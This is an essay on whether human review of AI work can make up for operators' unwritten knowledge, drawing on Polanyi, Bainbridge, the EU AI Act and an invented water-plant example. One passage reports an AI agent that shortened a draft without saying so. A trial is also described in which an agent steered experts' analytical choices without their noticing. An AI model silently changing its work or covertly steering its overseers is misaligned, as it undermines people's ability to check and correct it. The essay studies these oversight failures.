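# Whether human review of AI work can replace the unwritten knowledge of human operators

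## What operators knew and what reviewers are asked to do

In human-in-the-loop review, the output of an AI system takes effect only after a person has had the chance to check it. The output may be a draft contract, a reading of a scan, a decision on a benefit claim or a work schedule. A reviewer checks the output, then approves, corrects or rejects what the AI has produced or proposes to do. Organisations often add this check when AI takes over work that their own staff used to do.

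An operator is a person who does the work or runs the process directly, such as a control-room technician, nurse, claims handler or account manager. Operators tend to know many things that aren't written down, such as which gauge reads high, what went wrong with a client four years ago, and why everyone on the ward bends a certain rule. Tacit context is this unwritten knowledge of a situation, its history and its purposes, which a person uses in the work, often without being able to state it in full. Once an AI does the work, the reviewer may be the only person left to supply tacit context. Whether a reviewer can do so by checking outputs depends first on what that knowledge consists of and how operators acquired it.

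### Two different jobs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper treats the period when the system is running as the most consequential stage, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

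An operator sees the pump or the patient directly, over hours and years, and finds out what happens after each action. The operator has to produce a result, such as water at the right pressure. A reviewer sees a proposal, together with whatever evidence the system or the employer attaches to it. As the EDPS points out, the system has by then already worked out which data are relevant and drawn a series of intermediate inferences from them. The reviewer has to produce a verdict, which may be an override, meaning a decision to reject or change what the AI recommends. Operators pick up knowledge of the situation as a by-product of the job, while reviewers have to acquire it separately unless they bring it from an earlier job.

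In an invented example, an AI system plans pump maintenance at a water plant from the plant's log. The log lists the backup pump as sound. The operators know it has been unreliable since a storm, but nobody has logged this. The AI proposes overhauling the main pump while the backup carries the load.

The AI's reasoning is sound, but its plan is a missing-context error, which is an output that fits all the information the AI had but is wrong because of a fact it lacked. The system would also have no reason to use deferral, a rule by which an AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The EDPS says people often mistakenly assume that systems will defer whenever a case is atypical. Many systems have no mechanism for deferral. A mechanism that responds to uncertainty would not help much in the water-plant case, because nothing in the log indicates uncertainty.

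### Knowledge that people cannot tell, and knowledge they have not told

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His article *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives the examples that have since become standard. People can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot explain how. They also ride bicycles without knowing how they stay upright. A cyclist who starts to tip should steer toward the tilt, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Memorizing this rule does not keep a beginner upright.

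Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is awareness of what a person is attending to. Subsidiary awareness covers the clues a person relies on while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to riding and relies on many small muscular movements, which the cyclist may be unable to identify because they stay out of focus. Focusing on them can even spoil the performance, as when a pianist starts to concentrate on his fingers and freezes.

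Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not say which syllables these were when asked. A critic, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years and then, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. An operator who dislikes the sound of a pump and cannot say why may be in a similar position. Polanyi adds that people can be entirely wrong about how they do something and still do it well, which is a problem for anyone hoping to collect operators' knowledge by asking for explanations.

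He concluded more broadly that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." A person who memorises a driving manual still has to connect the words to the pedals. On this view, even the log entry "sound" needs a reader who knows what the technicians at that plant mean by it, which could be an hour's run under load or a glance at the casing.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge more mysterious than necessary. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins defends a division from his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. His account is more useful than Polanyi's for thinking about review because it separates what people just haven't written down from what is hard to write down.

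Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that anyone else needs it, a case Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People who have such knowledge can make it explicit just by telling others, at least a bit at a time. The state of the backup pump is a clear example. Any operator could have typed it into the log in ten seconds, and perhaps nobody did because everyone on the shift already knew.

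Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as balance on a bicycle does. The person who has it cannot describe it, but scientists could in principle. Stephen Henry, a clinician who reviewed the book, gives the example of a patient whose rash depends on slight changes in skin temperature and antibody levels. The patient cannot report how the rash develops, but a machine that measured both could record it. The knack of hearing that a pump is labouring is probably somatic too, and a vibration sensor might capture it.

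Collective tacit knowledge rests on social judgement. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people around. Collins sees no way to write such judgement down, "as far as we can foresee". At the water plant, an operator might know which interruptions the town will tolerate and which will lead the mayor to complain.

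If most tacit context is relational, most of it could be written down, but until someone shares it, it is as hard to acquire as the deeper sorts. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* offers a little evidence that a large share is relational. He and his colleagues filmed routine medical visits, then interviewed the doctors and patients with the recording in front of them. Most of the doctors' and patients' comments concerned things they had merely failed to notice at the time. The method favours that result, though, because an interview can collect only what people can put into words. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. Much of the tacit knowledge involved was relational, and they still needed contact with people who had it. A reviewer who never meets the operators lacks that contact.

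Polanyi's example of recognising faces once seemed beyond machines, because nobody could state the rule for doing it. Engineers have since trained systems on examples instead, and face recognition is now common enough for lawmakers to regulate. So people's inability to put a skill into words no longer shows that an AI cannot acquire it. The AI lacks much tacit context for a simpler reason, which is that no example, reading or note of it ever reached the system. The backup pump's trouble since the storm, for example, is easy to put into words, but the AI never received that information.

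### Bainbridge on what automation leaves behind

Operators' knowledge also fades. The classic account of this is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It covers process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony, Bainbridge meant an outcome directly opposite to the one people might expect. She used the word "operator" both for the person who ran the plant before automation and for the person who remains after it. Much of what she described is a reviewer's job with the added duty of stepping in.

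She starts with designers, who may see people as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them from the system. Designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators whatever they cannot work out how to automate. This can leave operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought for how anyone will do them. Operators generally still have to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

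Taking over requires, among other things, what Bainbridge called working storage, the running picture an operator keeps of the current state of the process. It contains the results of the operator's earlier predictions and decisions that will be useful for later ones, rather than raw readings. In the invented plant, "don't count on the backup if pressure drops" would be one such item. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the automatic controls and must act quickly has minimal information to act on. Human-factors researchers now use the related term situation awareness, which means an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

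Besides the running picture, operators have longer-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, and this too depends on doing the work. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they develop this kind only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Manual skill also fades. An experienced controller moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. He may then be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged adjustment.

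This led Bainbridge to warn about later generations of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and there was concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The same concern applies when organisations judge AI review today. If the first reviewers of the water-plant AI are the old pump crew, they will catch the bad plan because they know the pump. Management may then conclude that review works, even though the crew succeeded because of what they learned in their previous job. Bainbridge raised this as a concern and had no measurements of it, but later researchers have measured the loss of skill in several occupations.

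Monitoring is no easier than taking over. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Later experiments studied a related weakness, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less when it has usually been right. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the trend shows only once it is beyond control.

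Bainbridge argued that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, considering more dimensions and applying more exact criteria. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so the monitor can only judge at some higher level whether the decisions look acceptable. But the organisation may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and if so, the monitor's sense of what is acceptable is a poor standard.

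The argument is strong when the person and the AI work from the same facts, but weaker when they don't. A pump operator may be worse at scheduling than the AI and still know something about the backup pump that makes the AI's schedule unworkable. The operator doesn't need to be better at calculation to notice that the schedule relies on that pump. In such a case, what remains of her objection is whether the reviewer still knows this fact, and who will know it in ten years.

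Bainbridge considered several remedies but was not very optimistic about any of them. Operators could take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The computer could work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. She thought it would be a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A milder version of that idea is the seeded error, a known mistake that an organisation places among real outputs to measure whether reviewers catch it. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, but running the process manually also kept the operators in practice.

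*Ironies of Automation* is a short essay that draws on other people's studies and on observation of plants. Its hardest cases are emergencies that unfold in seconds or minutes, while many AI reviewers have hours. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A reviewer with a free afternoon could walk over to the pump house and ask, but only if something prompted the question.

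### Work as planned and work as people do it

A diligent reviewer with no operating experience would probably turn to the written procedures. Safety researchers have studied the gap between such procedures and the work itself for decades. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes work-as-imagined, the spoken or unspoken assumptions people hold about how work should go, from work-as-done, which is how people actually do it, in a given case or routinely. People who plan their own day quickly notice a mismatch and adjust, but those who plan other people's work from another place and time get little feedback and rely on information that is incomplete, late and partly obsolete. An AI that plans from a log is in the same position as these remote planners, and so is a reviewer who knows the plant only through that log.

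*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an operating-theatre case from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods. Hospitals had introduced new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. The anaesthetic teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on it unless they worked around its design before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window on the screen. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again each time. Someone who knew the equipment only from its manual would have taken "normal" to mean a different screen.

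There can also be too many formal rules to follow. Some publicly funded health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force, and Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that requiring staff to follow all of them all the time would shut the system down. Staff therefore have to judge which policies matter in each case.

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, examined that judgement. He prefers to see procedures as resources that people must fit to circumstances their writers could not foresee, so that safety comes from skill at judging when and how to adapt. The contrasting view is that procedures represent the safest way to do a job and safety comes from following them. His main example is aircraft maintenance between flights, where the right tool may be missing, the aircraft may be parked far from base, or the crew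 may have half an hour before the next departure. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages. An AI system that works from those records, or a reviewer who checks its output against them, will probably interpret the signature as the supervisors do. The mechanics also keep unofficial notes, so some of the "unwritten" knowledge does exist on paper.

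Dekker's other case is the 1998 crash of a large passenger aircraft near Halifax, Nova Scotia, which killed all 229 people on board. After the pilots noticed smoke, the co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The crew did not know how badly damaged the aircraft was or how much time they had. The fire spread until nobody could control the aircraft. Dekker took the account from a January 1999 newspaper article, and it does not establish that a faster descent would have saved anyone. It does illustrate his dilemma that people may cause a disaster either by sticking to a rule when the signs call for something else or by departing from it without knowing enough.

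### When operators are wrong

Dekker's own paper gives reasons to doubt that the operator knows best. Rules written for the worst case do not match most days' work, so people start to depart from them slightly. Each small departure that succeeds becomes the new normal, so the next is also only a small step. Punctuality is much easier to measure than the safety a crew has given up to achieve it. An unwritten practice at the water plant might reflect twenty years of experience with a difficult valve, or it might equally be a shortcut that has not yet gone wrong, and the two can feel the same to the crew.

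Studies of accidents often find that someone broke a procedure first. One study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that such studies look only at flights that ended badly, and that safe flights may involve just as many deviations. His objection is sound, but it shows only that deviation is a poor predictor of accidents, and leaves open which deviations were wise.

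*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is the best-known attempt to say when an expert's judgement deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying error and bias, and Klein for studying fire commanders and others who decide well under pressure. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting can meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not, and forecasters with decades of experience may have learned little from it. In either case, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement deserves trust.

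By that test, tacit context varies in reliability. Pumps obey physics and an operator finds out within seconds whether one has started, so a feel for the main pump, which runs every day, is probably worth having. The backup seldom runs, so the operators' view of it may rest on a few bad starts, which the storm may or may not have caused. Still, "it failed to start twice" would be an observation rather than an intuition, and a reviewer could have someone test it. A claims handler's sense that an applicant is lying is much less reliable, because handlers rarely learn the truth about the claims they turn down. Applying operators' knowledge to AI output will therefore bring in some of their errors too.

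### Why review became the usual safeguard

Lawmakers and organisations chose human review mostly for reasons that have little to do with tacit context. The EDPS describes a worry that machines will make opaque, biased or discriminatory decisions, and says people increasingly regard human involvement as a necessary remedy. In 1983 Bainbridge expected humans to keep some role because the public would not accept high-risk systems without one. Organisations can also add a check at the end without changing the rest of the process. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, in less specific terms than the European Union.

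The EU's requirement is in its AI Act. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Lawyers may have to decide whether an AI maintenance planner at a water plant is such a component. These duties are not yet binding. Amendments in 2026 postponed them, and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, originally due in August 2027.

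Article 14 also requires that the overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Psychologists use the term for following a system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act on evidence of a problem when the system gives no advice.

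In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history barely explains why. They also point out that the provider must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and controls workload, training and working conditions. They see a risk that providers will treat a printed warning as enough. Awareness alone may do little, and some designers prefer cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think before accepting advice, for example by having them record a judgement before seeing the AI's.

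While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament expressed a doubt close to Bainbridge's. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases, and that people in this role miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The final recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, no longer contain that explicit warning.

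The abilities listed in Article 14 all concern the AI system, including its limits, output and stop button, rather than the pump, the patient or the client. An overseer could therefore have all of them without knowing about the storm. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, and a demanding regulator could interpret that to include knowledge of the plant.

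## Why checking an output does not by itself supply missing context

An error caused by missing context is consistent with all the information the AI had, so a careful reader will find no contradiction, odd figure or faulty step in the output. A reviewer who sees only the output and the records behind it lacks the same context as the AI. To catch the error, the reviewer must already know the missing fact, or someone must find it out.

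This leaves open how often reviewers succeed. Many know a great deal about the plant, the ward or the client, and remembering one fact can be enough to stop a bad plan. But their success then depends on several conditions besides careful reading.

### Four conditions for a catch

To stop the overhaul plan at the invented water plant, a reviewer must know about the backup's trouble since the storm. Something on the screen must bring that trouble to mind. The reviewer must pay attention to this plan rather than click through it, and must then be able to act, which takes time, authority and enough evidence to convince whoever wants the overhaul done. If each chance assumes that the conditions before it hold, the chance of catching the error is the product of the four:

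chance of a catch = P(knows the fact) × P(what is on screen brings it to mind) × P(attends) × P(can act)

Suppose the values are 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. These are illustrative guesses for a case in which only some reviewers came from the pump crew, the plan mentions the backup in one line and includes no question about it, and most reviewers read most plans. The product is 0.216, so the review catches the error about 22% of the time, although each condition holds at least half the time.

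| Situation | Knows the fact | Fact comes to mind | Attends | Can act | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Perfect attention | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Every reviewer knows about the storm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |
| A better reminder on the screen | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 39% |
| A better reminder, but tired reviewers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24% |

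Perfect attention adds only about five points, because a reviewer who reads every word still has to know about the storm and think of it. A better reminder, such as a question beside the plan about when the backup last ran under full load, adds about 17. An employer who responds to a missed error by telling reviewers to concentrate harder can therefore expect little improvement. Attention tends to fall when a system is usually right, so 0.8 may be optimistic, but even perfect attention would not raise the figure above 27%.

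As the last row shows, most of the gain disappears if the plant puts forty of these reminder questions on every screen and reviewers start skimming. The product also can never exceed its smallest term, so a reviewer who has never worked at the plant or talked to anyone who has will catch almost none of these errors, however alert and powerful that reviewer is.

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have much the same information. If the two were entirely independent, the chance that at least one caught the error would rise from 22% to about 39%. But they work in the same office and look at the same screen. If both know about the storm or neither does, and seeing the screen reminds both or neither, they can differ only in their attention and their power to act, and the chance rises only to about 28%.

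### What an operator meets along the way

The formula fits an operator badly because the operator does not have to know the fact beforehand. Before taking the main pump apart, a technician would normally start the backup and watch the pressure. If the backup runs poorly or cuts out, a technician who already knew about the fault is reminded of it, and one who joined last week and has never heard of the storm learns about it within minutes.

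Someone who does the work also has several chances to discover an unrecorded fault. A person organising an overhaul might walk past the backup, look for spare parts in the store and ask a colleague to cover a shift. If each of these had an even chance of revealing the fault, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Real occasions are not independent, since a crew that takes the fault for granted may not mention it on any of them. Still, a reviewer often has only one chance to discover it, while reading a screen.

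People probably share much relational tacit knowledge, which they could easily put into words but have not, in conversation without deciding to. For example, a colleague hears that the overhaul is on Thursday and asks, "With that backup?" An AI that drafts the plan from the log in a few seconds has no such conversation, and the reviewer who receives the plan hasn't had it either.

Doing the work does not guarantee that people will notice missing context in time. A hurried crew could strip down the main pump first and discover the problem only when the town's water pressure drops. But the crew would remember it the next time, while a reviewer who approves the plan from an office may never hear what happened.

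### Which errors a reviewer can see

Some errors are visible in the output itself. A maintenance plan may assign one technician to two sites at the same time, or list parts whose prices do not add up to the total. A competent, careful reader can find these errors, and a program can find many of them.

Other errors become visible when someone compares the output with other records. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study that used a game and a conveyor simulator, is a good example of such checking. The researchers used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, to implement experiments and draft analyses. Before using any analysis script on the results, they ran it on positive and negative controls, which are test data with known correct answers. An automated gate then checked every reported number against the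 logged files. The project's checks caught an agreement statistic that wrongly included decisions made without ammunition, and a draft that an agent had shortened without saying so. Someone who read only the shortened draft could easily have missed the cut, but anyone who compared it with the earlier version would have seen it.

Checking an output against records is reliable only if the records are reliable and the reviewer thinks of the right comparison. Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, describes a customer workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in which users checked that an answer had sources but not whether anyone had updated those sources in 2026, and nobody had. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a related failure they call "legitimacy laundering", in which documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited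 passages do not support. A reviewer can detect this by reading the passages.

At the water plant, a careful reviewer who checked the log would find the backup listed as sound and become more confident in a bad plan. With only the log to go on, only someone who knows the plant could spot the error. Another record, such as an electrician's invoice from the week after the storm, might reveal it, but the reviewer would need a reason to look for one. Once a technician enters the fault in the log, a routine comparison of the plan with the log can catch the error.

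Organisations can easily misjudge a review process that catches visible errors more often than missing-context errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which 90 are visible in the output and 10 are missing-context errors. If reviewers catch 95% of the visible errors and 22% of the others, they catch about 88 overall, which looks like a strong result. However, about eight of the 12 or so they miss are missing-context errors. The organisation might not even count those eight, because whoever does the counting may lack the same facts as the reviewers did.

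### What the output leaves out

An omission gives the reviewer even less to react to than a false statement does. The water-plant plan at least names the backup pump, which may jog the reviewer's memory. If the AI instead presents three possible dates for the overhaul and never mentions hiring a temporary pump, a reviewer comparing the dates is choosing from a list that leaves out the best solution.

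*The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by company executive Tony Bader, describes the same situation in offices. A recruiter reviews a shortlist, a procurement director reviews a ranked list of suppliers, and each approves the final choice. By then the AI has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. The recruiter can reject anyone on the shortlist, but she cannot use what she knows about an applicant whose name she never sees. For example, she may remember that a certain small firm trains its staff unusually well, but she can't apply that knowledge unless someone from that firm makes the shortlist.

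Work that looks thoroughly sourced can also have omissions. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists, says that a researcher needs to check whether the papers cited in an AI's literature review support its claims and whether the system overlooked conflicting evidence. The researcher can check the claims by reading the cited papers, but must already know the field or search it again to find overlooked evidence, because reading the cited papers won't reveal uncited ones.

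An output can also omit doubts that were clear in its source. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported material into a polished document that no longer shows its original uncertainty. A technician might write "backup OK, ran ten minutes, no load", which an AI could summarise as "backup available". Each step is defensible, but the summary leaves out the words that would have made an experienced reviewer suspicious. A reviewer can recover them by reading the original entry, so this omission is fairly easy to fix.

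### When the AI takes over the analysis

Relins and Birks (2026), of the University of Leeds, make a stronger claim in the context of policing. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, they argue that human review makes sense for some AI systems but is "conceptually incoherent" for many uses of others. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. Its argument depends on the difference between narrow AI, which performs one defined task such as comparing two faces, and general-purpose AI, which is built on large language models and will attempt almost anything a user can describe in words.

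A narrow tool produces something like a risk score, and testers have measured how often such scores are wrong. The officer who receives the score adds information that the model did not have, weighs the tool's known weaknesses, applies professional judgement and takes responsibility. He only has to decide whether the score makes sense in the wider situation, not check the calculation. He knows the wider situation because he still handles the rest of the case.

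A general-purpose system can write an analyst's whole assessment. To find an error in it, Relins and Birks argue, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. A reviewer who already knows it did not need the system, and any other reviewer must repeat the work that the system was supposed to save. On their account, organisations must therefore trade productivity gains against meaningful oversight.

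Relins and Birks add that the form of these outputs makes the problem worse. Open-ended text often has no settled standard of correctness. A summary can mislead through what it stresses or omits even if every statement in it is true. The text is also fluent, and it often comes with a justification that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A colleague's bad reasoning is at least some guide to the quality of the conclusion, but they think that well-written AI text provides no comparable guide.

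The dilemma is too strict in one respect, because a reviewer can often refute an analysis without being able to produce the right one. The pump operator who objects to the overhaul needs only one fact, not the knowledge to schedule maintenance for the entire plant. Partial checks also help. A supervisor could have an analyst redo five summaries in every hundred from scratch to estimate the error rate roughly, with a twentieth of the labour of redoing them all, though this would do little to identify which of the other 95 were wrong.

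The dilemma also understates the problem. Relins and Birks treat repeating the analysis as expensive but real verification. But a reviewer who works from the same file will probably reproduce any error caused by missing context. An analyst who rereads the log will conclude, as the AI did, that the backup is sound. To catch the error, the reviewer has to repeat the parts of the job that brought in outside information, such as visiting the pump house or speaking to the witness.

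How far their argument extends beyond policing seems to depend less on the type of AI than on whether the reviewer still does the work that supplies the context. The water-plant scheduler could be a narrow tool, built only to plan maintenance and tested for years, and it would still remove the occasions when planners used to hear about the backup. But a social worker who uses a general-purpose model to draft a report after spending an hour with a family has a good chance of noticing what is missing. Her manager, who was not there, would find the same report much harder to check. Relins and Birks come close to this point when they observe that an AI summary of an incident may seem a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

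One proposal is for police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evaluated it for specific police tasks. Such evaluation would help with errors that a tester can define in advance, but less with facts specific to one street or family, which no tester could have included.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a preference

Even an expert who stays closely involved may leave important choices to the AI. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The company's researchers tested this in a randomised trial (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each analysed data with an AI coding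 agent and then recommended whether to expand or end a programme.

The programme offered advice to farms in a fictional cooperative. The analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight them. Each choice had two defensible options, listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). For productivity, they were crop yield per hectare and yield relative to operating costs. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a separate flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent made the best honest case for its side, and the participants did not know it had been assigned one.

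On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. The agent's preference shifted it by an estimated 17 points. If the preference had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 7% of such trials (p = 0.069), which misses the conventional 5% threshold. But the four analytical choices could also influence the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of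 the time. With only 50 people, this finding is suggestive and needs another trial to confirm it.

This experiment did not test whether people catch errors, because none of the options was wrong. Someone who had worked at a real cooperative might know that fuel prices jumped that year, or that several large farms had joined the programme only on paper, and so have reason to prefer one measure or one group of farms over another. Such knowledge would enter the analysis through the four choices, but participants mostly let the agent settle them. A later reviewer looking for mistakes would find none. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, makes this point about software reviews, where an agent's early preference for one design can pass every check because the design is not faulty.

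The order of events helps explain the result. According to KIberblick, the AI agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or proposal they meet, which psychologists call anchoring. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

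There are several reasons not to apply the 86% figure to reviewers in general. The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides, used one task with synthetic data, and registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or a bias runs against their own. The trial provides some evidence on this. KIberblick reports that participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it.

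People who know the subject may do better. In research on how people use its coding agent, Anthropic found that users with expertise in the field of their task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Programming skill did not make the same difference. The research was observational, so other differences between users may explain part of the gap. The findings fit the idea that the facts a reviewer brings matter more than the ability to follow the AI's technical steps.

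### Who decides when a person approves

The organisational scholar Nicolai Foss discussed the trial in a November 2026 essay, which Heil summarises and quotes. Foss borrows the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. A manager may have the right to approve an investment while the subordinate who gathered and analysed the information decides in practice. Foss suggests that an AI agent can end up in the subordinate's position, although he notes that agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense.

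Tacit context complicates the comparison because the AI and the reviewer have different information. The AI has processed more of the plant's data than the reviewer ever will, while the reviewer may know about the storm. A reviewer from the old crew could therefore exercise real authority over the overhaul plan, but would only be approving the AI's decisions on most other plans. Experimenters have measured how much such private information improves people's decisions. It can help only when the reviewer recognises that it matters in the case at hand.

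Foss says that oversight requires expertise, independence of judgement and effective authority. Expertise corresponds roughly to knowing the fact. Independence affects whether the reviewer thinks of it, because a reviewer who accepts the AI's assumptions before looking at the evidence will tend to think of facts that bear on those assumptions. Foss warns that such a reviewer may provide little independent scrutiny, even if conscientious. This is why high attention cannot compensate for a poor reminder in the formula.

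His third requirement, effective authority, covers time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that a UK parliamentary committee took a similar view of automated decisions in September 2026. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a judgement that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need genuine permission and practical power to act in the time available. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that developers and policymakers keep urging users to audit and double-check the work of AI agents, although the mechanisms for doing so effectively are "virtually absent".

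*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can gain authority through an organisation's rules, whatever their technical quality. The water plant could cause this unintentionally by requiring a written justification for every override but none for an approval. A reviewer who half-remembers a story about a storm would then have a good reason to keep quiet. People with tacit context are often fairly sure of it but have no document to point to, so a rule that demands documentary evidence excludes the knowledge that the plant hoped the reviewer would contribute.

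Foss also warns against relying on the number of approvals. In the researchers' supplementary simulations, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same combination of approaches in 91% of 123 runs. Three departments that each consult the same AI may therefore approve the same investment for the same reasons, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the investment is sound. Foss accepts that AI may handle some decisions better than people, and he does not conclude that people should be involved in every one.

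### When checking is easier than doing

People can often check a result much more easily than they can produce it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check. A proof-checking program can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language without any information about how the author found it. If reviewing AI work were like this, reviewers would need only a fraction of the operators' knowledge, and it would be a mistake to demand that they know everything operators knew.

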